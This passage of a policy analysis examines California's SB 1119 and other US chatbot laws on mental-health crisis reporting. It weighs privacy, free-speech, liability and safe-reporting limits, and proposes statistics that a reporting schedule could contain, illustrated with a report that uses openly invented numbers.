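California passed a second, much longer law in 2026, SB 1119, which the legislature named after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It covers chatbots that children may use. Operators must offer parental controls, limit a child to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, and assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot.

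The enacted text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires two channels for complaints. Each operator must let outsiders, such as a parent or teacher, report an incident to the company. By January 2028 the attorney general must also set up a way for consumers to complain to the state. Both channels depend on someone outside the company noticing and reporting a problem. The text does not require companies to tell the state when a child comes to harm, though descriptions of the law mention "incident reporting", which could suggest otherwise. Virginia's Senate bill was much stronger because it set a 15-day deadline for operators themselves to report.

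If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and preserve the relevant chats for at least three years. If it judges a child's risk of suicide or self-harm to be both credible and imminent, the company has to alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, and keep the relevant chats afterwards.

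The preserved chats could be important evidence in a lawsuit. They would also make serious incidents easy to count, since each operator will have a file of them, but operators don't have to publish or even report the count.

The law requires a company to have an independent audit of its child safety measures by January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later. The company must have another audit every two years, and before a major update if its own risk assessment shows more danger to children. The auditor examines the company's policies and the tests it ran on its safeguards. The company must send a summary to the attorney general and post a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

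SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors. California enacted AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the shorter version should apply. It omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 covers them. Both versions have the same main deadlines and confidentiality rules.

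These audits could improve the referral count, but the law does not guarantee that they will. An auditor must describe how a company tested its safeguards, and a good auditor would ask what share of children in crisis the software missed. But a company could satisfy the section with a bad test of its classifier, as long as it documented the test and the auditor reported it accurately. The audits also cover only child users, while the count under SB 243 includes adults. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including the makers of most specialised companion apps, have no audit duty until 2032.

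An earlier version of the bill, from spring 2026, required the attorney general to publish a yearly report and to let qualified researchers use anonymised data from the audits, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. A later California Legislature analysis adds that the report was to summarise each audit and give trends and rates of compliance. The enacted text includes neither the report nor the researchers' access, although GovBuddy's own summary of the law still mentions the report. For the second year running, California passed a law that gives outsiders much less than the regular data first proposed.

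Companies had a large part in shaping the result. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations. OpenAI, which had argued against state regulation a year earlier, said it was happy to support the final version. Forlini's source would not disclose which points were most contentious, so nobody outside the talks can say who wanted the public report removed or why.

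Other critics disagreed about whether the bill went too far. *AB 2023*, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a matching bill in the other chamber, reports that a startup group objected to disproportionate costs, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the protections too weak. The revenue threshold addresses much of the startups' complaint about audits but adds to the institute's concern, because a small companion app may be riskier for a lonely teenager than a large general assistant.

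### Which chatbots have to report

A reporting duty is of little use if it doesn't cover the most popular chatbots. California's definition covers a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. That exclusion should not apply to ChatGPT, which many people use for productivity but many others talk to about their feelings.

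Lawyers tend to agree, with some caution. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) note that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for, and conclude that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The industry coalition had raised this concern in 2025, asking whether a chatbot that ran a mock job interview was meeting a social need, and whether remembering an earlier question amounted to a relationship.

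These questions about the wording are fair, but the coalition's broader claim that general-purpose chatbots don't present the same risks as companion apps looks weak given OpenAI's own figures on ChatGPT users in crisis. California's legislature also used this definition in a law it named after a boy who had talked to ChatGPT, so it's hard to argue that legislators meant to leave ChatGPT out.

Oregon's definition is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The maker of a general assistant that remembers users and keeps up personal dialogue could argue that it doesn't ask unprompted emotional questions, or that they designed it for something else.

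As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) had a similar three-part definition and exempted general-purpose models unless companies offered them as companions or they behaved like companions. The final version, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), dropped that exemption and adopted wording close to California's, without the reference to social needs. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that the new wording may cover even ordinary business chatbots that try to build brand loyalty.

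Colorado's law is broader still. It covers publicly available AI that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all seem to fit, although a company might argue that its product primarily does something else, such as writing code.

The same company could therefore have to publish a referral count in Washington but not in Oregon. This gap matters because many of the delusional episodes people described to the Human Line Project also involve general assistants.

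Another gap is that Adam's Law applies almost entirely to operators that admit children. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, so it mainly has to check ages and publish how it does so. This exemption makes sense for parental controls, but it also removes the independent audit, which could have tested safeguards that adults rely on. SB 243 has no such exemption, so Anthropic will still have to report its referrals if Claude counts as a companion chatbot.

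### Federal bills, confidential orders and a one-year review

Congress was still considering several chatbot bills in September 2026. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make operators check ages but, as introduced, would not make them publish statistics on users in crisis. Another Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would make operators monitor conversations for suicidal thoughts and give resources to the user and, if the user is a minor, to the parents. Operators could use this monitoring to produce a public count, but the bill focuses on helping individual families. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

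The Federal Trade Commission can already demand far more detail than the states do. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after releasing a chatbot. Unlike readers of a public report, the commission can ask follow-up questions if a figure makes no sense.

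The answers are mostly confidential because the law protects trade secrets and other sensitive business information. The commission can publish general findings, but this may take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and released its staff report in September 2024. As of December 2026, it does not seem to have published findings on chatbots. Such an order also covers only one period, so it can't replace a figure that companies must update every year.

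Virginia is still deciding what to require. In August 2026, JCOTS, the legislature's technology commission, set out options that include a duty to report "adverse incidents". That category includes crisis referrals, so the resulting counts would have the same weaknesses as other states' counts, and the name would make them sound more alarming.

The commission also proposed a review of the data after one year. None of the four states that already require a referral count requires such a review in its reporting clause. It would give Virginia's legislators a fixed date to ask whether anyone had used the figures and whether companies had counted the same thing. Annual reports would by then provide only one figure per company, too few to show a trend. Quarterly reports, which Virginia's House bill would have required, would provide up to four, enough to check at least whether a company's count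 jumped whenever it changed its software.

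## Privacy, free speech and liability limits

Four states now require companies to report referral counts, which reveal almost nothing about individual users and little about how well a chatbot works. A law that required more, such as the share of users with signs of psychosis or the share of crises a chatbot missed, would meet stronger objections. These concern the scanning of private chats, companies' free speech rights, the use of the reported figures in lawsuits, and the effect that publicity about suicide can have on vulnerable people.

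### Scanning private conversations

An operator can't count conversations about suicide without scanning all conversations, most of which are about other things. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some may stop if they learn that a classifier scans every message to produce a government statistic.

Supporters of reporting can reply that classifiers already scan the messages, because state chatbot laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts. Once a classifier has flagged a conversation so that the chatbot can show a hotline number, including that conversation in a weekly total reveals nothing more about the user.

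That is true of the total, but a useful statistic requires more monitoring. The state laws mainly cover suicide and self-harm, so detecting psychosis, mania or emotional dependence would often require new scanning. To check accuracy, people have to read some of the chats, including ones the software did not flag. A yearly count of people also requires keeping a record of which accounts were flagged.

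Operators could avoid some of this by publishing weekly counts, which need no long-term record, and by having reviewers read only chats that users agreed to share, as the makers of the Ash chatbot did. But users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the error rates would be less certain.

Outsiders can also obtain records that operators make to count crisis conversations. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. A reporting law could reduce this risk by requiring operators to keep the totals but delete the flags on individual conversations after a short period for checking.

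An operator that complied with a reporting law would still have other privacy duties. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warns that a company can meet every disclosure requirement in California's SB 243 and still face a class action under wiretapping law if its chatbot records conversations without proper consent.

### Services that cannot count

A language model can run entirely on the user's own phone or laptop, so the company that released it may never receive the conversation and may have nothing to scan.

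An app maker could still have each phone run a classifier and report whether it flagged a conversation, with some answers deliberately false. Suppose each phone reports the truth 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. A single answer reveals little about the phone's owner, but the company knows how many false answers to expect and can correct the total for them. If 150,000 of 100 million users have a flagged conversation, the typical error is about 9,600, or 6%. If 1,500 of one million do, it is about 960, or 64%, which makes the figure nearly useless. The classifier's own mistakes would add to these errors.

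Encryption complicates reporting. A messaging service can carry texts it can't read, but the computer that produces a chatbot's reply has to process the user's words in readable form. Some companies do this inside sealed hardware that their staff can't inspect, or keep no readable copy afterwards. Proton, for example, says its chatbot Lumo keeps no logs and that the company cannot read saved chats. Such a company could run a classifier during each conversation and keep only a running total of those flagged, but clinicians could not go back and check whether the flags were correct.

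Virginia may face this conflict in its own law. JCOTS suggests that accounts for minors keep no data between chats by default, and that operators report cases where a chatbot responds inappropriately to a user in crisis. Keeping a running total would satisfy the first proposal, but operators usually have to examine the chats to find the inappropriate responses.

A law that required every service to produce verified counts would in effect ban the most private designs, which is a lot to give up for a statistic. California's AB 587, a 2022 law on social media reports, exempted services on which users could only send each other direct messages. A chatbot law could similarly let a company declare that it cannot produce counts and explain why, while testers check its crisis responses with scripted conversations. Some companies might stop keeping logs to avoid reporting, but probably not many, because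 logs help them improve and personalise their chatbots.

### European rules on health data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing personal data about health, including mental health, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The ban covers more than medical records. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive if a reader could deduce a sensitive fact from them. The case concerned a Lithuanian official whose partner's name could have revealed his sexual orientation. In 2024 the court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

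By this reasoning, the label "possible suicidal intent" on an identifiable account is almost certainly health data, and probably is even if the classifier is wrong. An operator could ask users for explicit consent, but the count would then omit those who refused. The exceptions for public health, substantial public interest and statistics depend on EU or national law, which must be proportionate and protect the people concerned.

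A European reporting law could therefore provide the legal basis for counting, if it described the processing clearly. A California law could not provide that basis for users in France, so an operator that scanned European chats only to give California a worldwide total would need another one. This is a good reason for states to request figures only for their own residents.

Published totals fall outside the EU's GDPR as long as nobody can identify a person from them. In the United States, a 2023 Washington State law also protects health information that companies infer with algorithms.

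### Small groups in published tables

A table can identify someone even if it contains no names. Suppose an operator reports that 46 users in the north of a region, 31 in the south and 4 on a small island showed signs of psychosis. Islanders who know that a neighbour uses the chatbot and has been behaving strangely may guess that the neighbour is one of the four. Including ages in the table could help them confirm the guess.

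The simplest protection is suppression, which means leaving out counts below a threshold. CDC's online death statistics, for example, withhold counts below ten for areas smaller than the whole country. If the operator hid only the 4, a reader could recover it by subtracting 46 and 31 from 81. The operator would also have to hide another count or the total, or merge the island with the south.

Suppression can fail when someone combines several tables. *Differential privacy* gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to each figure. The noise is commonly drawn from the Laplace distribution, which makes larger errors increasingly rare. A privacy parameter sets the amount of noise, and a smaller parameter gives more noise and more protection. At a parameter of 1, adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7, so readers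 can infer little from the result about whether that person was in the count.

If each user can add at most one to the count, the typical error is √2 divided by the parameter, or about 1.4 at a parameter of 1. It grows if a person can affect the figures more than once:

| What the operator publishes | Typical error | Beside 25,000 cases | Beside 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count of users | 1.4 | 0.006% | 28% |
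| 52 weekly counts of users, with a total parameter of 1 for the year | 74 | 0.3% | 15 times the count |
| One count of messages, up to 100 per user | 141 | 0.6% | 28 times the count |

The noise is therefore negligible in a large operator's national figures, and far smaller than classifier errors, but it makes small counts unreliable. Even in the first row, a true count of 5 would be published with an error of at least 50% about one time in twelve, and a rise from 5 to 7 could easily be noise.

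At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a companion app with 3,000 weekly users would have four or five cases a week. Its operator could publish a yearly figure or give the exact numbers to a regulator in confidence. Suppressing small counts or adding noise answers the objection to publishing, but not the one to scanning conversations, because neither method hides anything from the operator.

### Compelled disclosure in the United States

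The First Amendment limits laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts apply one of three tests, depending mainly on whether the speech is commercial:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (named after a 1985 case) | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without an undue burden |
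| Intermediate scrutiny | Most other commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly serves without going much further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech on topics the state chooses | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

Commercial speech usually means speech that proposes a transaction. In unclear cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so whether a court upholds a reporting law may depend on whether it considers the report commercial speech.

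AB 587 required large social media companies to report to California's attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the requirements to report on these kinds of content were probably unconstitutional.

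In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith wrote that the reports required by California's law would have made companies reveal their opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court said that compelled non-commercial speech gets full protection even if its purpose is transparency, rejecting California's argument that the law was a transparency measure about a product. The requirement to report counts of flagged posts also failed, because the counts depended on the definitions that companies would have had to disclose. California settled in early 2025, and the final judgment permanently blocks enforcement of part of the law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2025).

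Counts of suicidal conversations look easier to defend. An operator would report how many conversations met an outside body's case definition, without giving its own views on suicide or how a chatbot should discuss it. Smith also distinguished AB 587 from a Texas law that required platforms to report "high-level statistics" and did not name controversial topics. A chatbot law would have to name its topics, but whether a user has stated a plan to die is a less political question than whether a post is misinformation.

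A requirement to publish plain counts can also fail in court, as a later case shows. Another California law, SB 976, required platforms to publish how many minors used them and how many had parental consent for personalised feeds. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked that requirement. The judge found that the numbers were probably not commercial speech, partly because they described users' behaviour and not the quality of the product. He then applied strict scrutiny and found "no discernable contribution" to protecting minors. California did not appeal this point, so the appeals court did not review it, as Judge Nelson noted in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

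This reasoning is a problem for prevalence figures, which also describe users. The share of crisis conversations in which a chatbot failed to offer help is easier to defend, because it describes how well the product works and could matter to a parent choosing one. Legislators could also make a reporting requirement easier to defend by explaining who would use each figure and how that would protect people. The study of American water suppliers is some evidence that disclosure can protect people, since mailed reports seem to have reduced violations.

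Requiring companies to write assessments is legally riskier than requiring them to report numbers. The Ninth Circuit found that California's requirement for companies to assess risks to children probably compelled speech, according to NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case. In November 2025 the same court paused a California law on describing climate-related financial risks but left a law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions in force, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). At a hearing in January 2026, the judges discussed the difference between standardised data and narratives that require judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). A temporary pause is weaker evidence than a final ruling, but it fits the distinction in AB 587.

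California, Oregon and Washington are in the Ninth Circuit, but Colorado is not. Appeals courts in other circuits applied the more lenient *Zauderer* test to disclosure rules in Texas and Florida, so a national operator could win a challenge in California and lose one elsewhere.

### Challenges in 2026

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have sued over a chatbot law's reporting clause. In August, JCOTS thought it was too early to say whether companies would challenge state chatbot laws on free speech grounds. The first reports are not due until 2027, but a company that waits too long to sue may struggle to get a law temporarily blocked. When xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on software that generates fake nude images, the judge refused an injunction largely because the company had waited about three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

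Two other disputes are closer to mandatory reporting. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November over mental health warnings that the state wants on social media (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). A court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A state-written warning makes a company repeat the state's message, while a requirement to report a count does not.

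The other dispute concerns a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The challengers argue that the law compels speech and takes their trade secrets, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*. An operator could make the same argument against disclosing in detail how its classifier works, but the argument would be less plausible against reporting the number of users in crisis.

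Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In 2025, a Florida federal judge was cautious about treating them that way, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. The question matters more for laws that restrict what chatbots may say than for reporting mandates, since a report is a statement by the company.

Federal rules could override state ones. A December 2025 presidential order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national AI reporting standard that would replace conflicting state laws. In June 2026, the commission was still waiting for a Commerce Department review, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns against regulation. JCOTS notes that the order makes an exception for child safety, but that exception might not protect a state law that also counts adults.

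### Figures as evidence in lawsuits

A company's published figures are easy to use against it in an American court, because the rule against hearsay does not exclude a party's own statements. If a family sues over a suicide, a report that the chatbot missed 20% of crises could help show that the company knew of the danger, but it would not show that the chatbot caused that death.

Publication may add less to a company's legal risk than it seems, since people who sue can already demand internal records. But it tells others that a suit might succeed, and tells their lawyers what to ask for. Legislators have dealt with this in other fields by limiting how litigants can use safety reports:

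| Report | Who makes it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects and device failures | Mostly manufacturers | The report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused harm, but a court may still admit it |
| Device injuries in hospitals | Hospitals | Private litigants can't use the report unless the hospital knew it was false |
| Railway accidents | Railway companies | Nobody can use the report in a suit for damages over the accident |
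| Medical errors, under a law of 2005 | Doctors and hospitals, voluntarily | The report is confidential, but the patient's original records are not |

The railway rule is the best model for chatbots. Under it, the company that may be at fault has to report, officials can publish the data, and victims can still prove their case with other evidence. The rule for medical errors would not suit public statistics because its protection depends on confidentiality.

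A similar rule for chatbots should keep only the report itself out of court. If it also covered the internal measurements behind the report, a company could shield all its safety research by labeling it preparation for reporting. A company should lose the protection if it knowingly reports a false figure, and the protection should not stop an attorney general from enforcing the law. One state's rule might not bind federal courts or courts in other states, so only Congress could offer reliable protection nationwide.

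It is unclear how much protection from liability companies need. OpenAI published its 2025 estimates without any, while a family was suing it. It has not published new estimates since. Lawsuits could be one reason, but nobody outside the company knows.

Fear of lawsuits can also make a chatbot less helpful. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warns that vague duties to prevent harm could lead companies to restrict useful content on suicide and eating disorders. Requiring companies to report failure rates without protecting those figures from use in lawsuits could increase the pressure to restrict such content.

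### Writing about suicide safely

Some news coverage of suicide can lead to more deaths. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reviewed the evidence in the *BMJ* in 2020 and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after reports of a celebrity's suicide. Where the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. They found no clear effect from general coverage of suicide, though they could not rule one out for some kinds of story. An annual table is much more like general coverage than a report of a celebrity's suicide.

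The World Health Organization's guidance for journalists, updated in 2023, advises against describing methods or locations, publishing suicide notes, giving a single cause for a death, or making suicide seem normal or sensational. It recommends telling readers where to find help and publishing stories of people who coped with a crisis.

Published chatbot statistics should leave out any breakdown by method and any quotations from chats. An anonymised catalogue of incidents, like the one in Virginia's House bill, is riskier than a table because a short account can still identify a person or describe how they died. Officials could receive the full accounts and publish only broad categories. They should also withhold the exact phrases that got past a chatbot's safeguards, since readers could copy them.

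The figures also need careful wording. "0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent" is accurate, while "chatbot drives a million to the brink" adds an unsupported causal claim. The policy think tank ITIF makes a similar mistake when it describes California's report as covering "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation", because a count of referrals cannot show that connection.

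A fixed release date would make it harder for a company to publish bad figures on a busy news day, and would let officials brief journalists in advance. If a government agency publishes the figures, it can add the explanation and helpline numbers itself. Companies would then not have to repeat a state-written message, a requirement NetChoice is challenging in New York.

### What these limits rule out

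Privacy and safe-reporting guidance rule out publishing certain details but allow national totals. Free speech law is the most serious obstacle, because a court could strike down the whole reporting clause. Liability doesn't by itself rule out publishing anything, but it could affect how honestly companies measure what they report.

| Limit | Rules out, or makes very hard to defend | Only shapes |
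|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Publishing chats or tiny counts; scanning Europeans' chats for health signs solely under an American state's law; verified counts from services that never see the chats | How long operators keep flags, how finely they divide the figures, and how much noise they add |
| Free speech, in the Ninth Circuit | Making companies define or defend their views on contentious content | The choice between prevalence and failure rates, and the evidence legislators must gather |
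| Liability | No statistic | Whether litigants can use the report, and what happens if it is false |
| Safe reporting | Methods, suicide notes and identifiable stories | Wording, release date and who writes the explanation |

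## What a reporting schedule could contain

No authority has adopted a full schedule of mental health statistics for chatbots, but most of the parts already exist in separate systems. Disease surveillance uses common case definitions, the European Union has templates for transparency reports, four American states require a yearly count of referrals, and Australia's online safety regulator can demand detailed answers from companies and publish a summary. Researchers, clinicians and campaigners have also proposed measures, though few explain how to calculate them.

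### Published proposals

In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made one of the earliest detailed proposals in *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each kind of harmful output, companies would explain how they define and detect it, report how often it occurred, and analyse how well their safeguards worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to be affordable because a company could estimate the frequencies from a small sample. That works for common problems, such as wrong answers to medical questions, but not for suicidal intent, because at OpenAI's rate a random sample of 1,000 users would contain one or two cases. Their other suggestion, to have software narrow down the conversations before people judge them, works better for something so rare.

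*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, comes closest to listing the figures a schedule could contain. Oduro asks states to require figures on how often software detects a crisis, how often it misses one or raises a false alarm, and how long it takes to hand a user over to human help. Companies would send these figures to the state attorney general or another agency and keep a record of changes to their models.

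The three former officials who criticised OpenAI's figures drew up a much longer list. Georgetown Law suggests asking for the median response time to confirmed safety incidents and the share of complaints resolved within 24, 48 and 72 hours. Companies could produce these figures easily, but they could also improve them by closing complaints faster without fixing the problems. The list may have influenced the 42 attorneys general who, a month later, used almost the same words to ask AI companies to publish "detection and response timelines" and accept audits that regulators could review, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025).

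In comments to the Food and Drug Administration, published by Stanford HAI (2025), researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas asked companies to disclose which classifiers they use and how they consult clinicians. They called California's yearly report a step in the right direction, but wanted it standardised and open to academic researchers. They also wanted a trusted outside body to test chatbots, much as a US government institute tests face recognition software that companies submit. Such tests could compare products, but they could not show how many users are in crisis.

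Clinicians' and standards bodies have been less specific. According to Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association wants safety monitoring, incident reports and limits on how long companies keep sensitive chats. These aims conflict because an auditor can't check a chat that the company has deleted. Keeping a small random sample for a few months would be a reasonable compromise. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), written for an American Medical Informatics Association policy summit, lists enforceable transparency standards among its priorities but names no measures. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* describes how the health AI coalition reviewed earlier studies to build a testing framework, which is again meant for judging a product, not counting its users.

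In March 2026 the nonprofit Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and universities to a workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed it was not enough for each company to measure its own systems against its own rubrics. They also discussed having a trusted third party store sensitive conversations and give researchers access to them. The workshop's rules kept opinions anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether any company would hand over its data.

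The think tank ITIF favours lighter duties. It considers the referral rules and yearly count in California's law useful precautions for children, but otherwise wants the industry to write shared standards, including for escalating self-harm cases. It objects to laws that leave "harm" undefined. The objection is sound, but a precise case definition would address it better than less reporting would.

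Relying on the industry's own standards is riskier. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told a California working group that companies assess the same risk in different ways and can become less willing to keep a commitment when business incentives change. CDT (2025) cites a report that Google broke a 2023 promise to publish reports on its major new models.

### Candidate statistics

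Eight kinds of figure deserve consideration:

| Statistic | Question it helps answer | Main cost | Best reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs in each category | Is the problem growing? | A classifier and regular human checks | The public |
| Classifier precision and recall | Can anyone trust the count? | Clinicians' time to read chats | The public, with the underlying sample open to researchers |
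| Crisis referrals shown and followed | Do people in crisis learn where to get help, and do they use it? | Low for referrals shown, but following users up means more tracking | The public for referrals shown, researchers for the rest |
| Share of poor responses | How often does the chatbot fail someone in crisis? | Clinicians' time to judge replies | The public |
| Times the chatbot raised self-harm first | Does the chatbot introduce the subject? | A second classifier and human review | A regulator |
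| Escalations to people or emergency services | What happens in the most urgent cases? | Low, because there are few | A regulator, with a yearly public total |
| Breakdowns by age, language and model version | Whom does the chatbot serve worst? | A separate audit sample for each group | A regulator and researchers |
| Changes of method | Is a rise or fall real? | Running the old and new software together | The public |

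The reported number of users with signs of a crisis should be an estimate corrected for the classifier's errors, because the raw count of flags can be several times too high. Each category also needs its own case definition. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues name the lack of a standard way to classify crises in open-ended conversations as one of the main obstacles to research. Suicide and self-harm are the best place to start, since clinicians already have scales for grading suicidal thoughts. Psychosis and emotional dependence could be added once trained readers agree well enough on which conversations count. This should not take too long, since research has concentrated on deaths by suicide, and the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports one expert's call to classify less severe harms quickly.

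Readers may mistake this figure for a forecast of deaths. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The figure can also rise simply because more people trust the chatbot enough to confide in it.

Operators should measure precision and recall on their own recent traffic, because precision depends on how rare crises are. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) charts the projected precision of three systems at different levels of prevalence. An operator could publish the same kind of chart so that regulators can see how its classifier would perform on a companion app or a homework tool.

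For referrals, the useful figure is the share of users in crisis who saw one, which avoids most of the problems with a plain total. It is much harder to establish whether anyone followed the referral. An operator can record a tap on a helpline link but not a call from another phone, and it cannot tell whether the call helped. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* points out that some users would rather keep talking to the chatbot than be passed to a person. A low rate of taps could therefore mean that the link was badly placed or that people saw it and declined. Researchers could study this with users who agree to take part, but publicly ranking companies by taps would reward them for pressing people to leave the conversation.

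The share of poor responses is the most valuable figure for judging a product, and probably the easiest to defend under American free speech law. Auditors need a checklist, because clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is "appropriate". One candidate comes from work by Santos and colleagues, as described by Saltz and Leibowicz. Four licensed mental health professionals chose five behaviours to look for: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the user to seek help, naming a specific resource, and inviting the user to keep talking. An auditor can answer yes or no to each. The checklist would need a separate entry for dangerous behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, so that good behaviours in the same reply could not outweigh it.

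A company could train its chatbot to include all five in a stock paragraph that doesn't help users. Averages could also hide failures in the most serious cases. Judd and colleagues found that one openly available model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk. Auditors should report results for the most explicit cases separately.

A count of the times a chatbot raised self-harm first, like the one California dropped from its law, would include some good practice, because helpline training teaches people to ask directly, "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" A regulator should receive separate counts for questions about safety, passing mentions and encouragement, because a single public total would mix good replies with harmful ones.

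Escalations are cases the operator passes to a person. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that sent self-harm cases to the police or connected the user directly with a person. OpenAI's reviewers could alert parents, though, so a report should list escalations to staff reviewers, parents, crisis counsellors and emergency services separately. More escalations are not necessarily better, because police visits can be dangerous, especially for some minorities, and fear of being held in hospital keeps some people from seeking help. If people judged how much a company cared by its public total, companies might call the police too readily.

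Breakdowns can reveal problems that an average hides, such as a classifier that works in English but fails in Thai. They take more work because each group needs its own sample. Measuring precision to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 flagged users, so doing it in ten languages takes about 10,000. Figures for small groups would also need to be suppressed to protect privacy. Breakdowns by age are feasible, since the Federal Trade Commission has already ordered seven chatbot companies to provide monthly complaint figures by topic and age group, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. Model versions are harder to compare. If lonely users stay with an older model because they are attached to it, that model will show more crises even if its responses are no worse.

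A record of changes in method takes little effort to keep and prevents many false conclusions. It should give the date of each change to the definition, classifier, threshold or underlying model, with an estimate of its effect on the figures. Without these estimates, even a long list of technical changes might not help readers interpret the figures.

### A filled-in report

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and its classifier flags 25,000 of them for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An independent team then checks the classifier. The operator's public report for the quarter, based on one week, could look like this (all the numbers are invented):

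| | Figure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 10,000,000 | – |
| Users flagged | 25,000 (0.25%) | – |
| Precision: 600 of 1,000 flagged users confirmed | 60% | 57–63% |
| Recall: 320 of 400 known cases flagged | 80% | 76–84% |
| Estimated users with signs | 18,750 (0.19%) | 17,400–20,100 (0.17–0.20%) |
| Share of these users who saw a crisis referral | 78% | 74–82% |
| Share of these users who got a poor response | 8% | 6–10% |
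| Users flagged last quarter, by the old classifier | 19,500 | – |
| Users the old classifier would have flagged this quarter | 20,000 | – |

With a precision of 60%, about 15,000 of the 25,000 flagged users meet the definition. Those 15,000 are 80% of all users who meet it, so the total is 15,000 / 0.8 = 18,750, or 0.19% of weekly users. The flagged rate of 0.25% would overstate that share by a third.

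The range depends on the size of the audit, which leaves a sampling error of about 2.6% of the precision figure and 2.5% of the recall figure. These errors are independent, so they combine as √(2.6² + 2.5²), or about 3.6%. Doubling that gives a range of roughly 7% either side of 18,750.

Finding the 400 known cases is the hard part, because the auditors would need a second, more sensitive search that did not depend on the operator's classifier. The range is calculated as if these 400 people were a random sample of everyone who meets the definition. If both searches miss people who hint at suicide or write in slang, the true number is higher than the reported estimate, and the printed range does not account for that.

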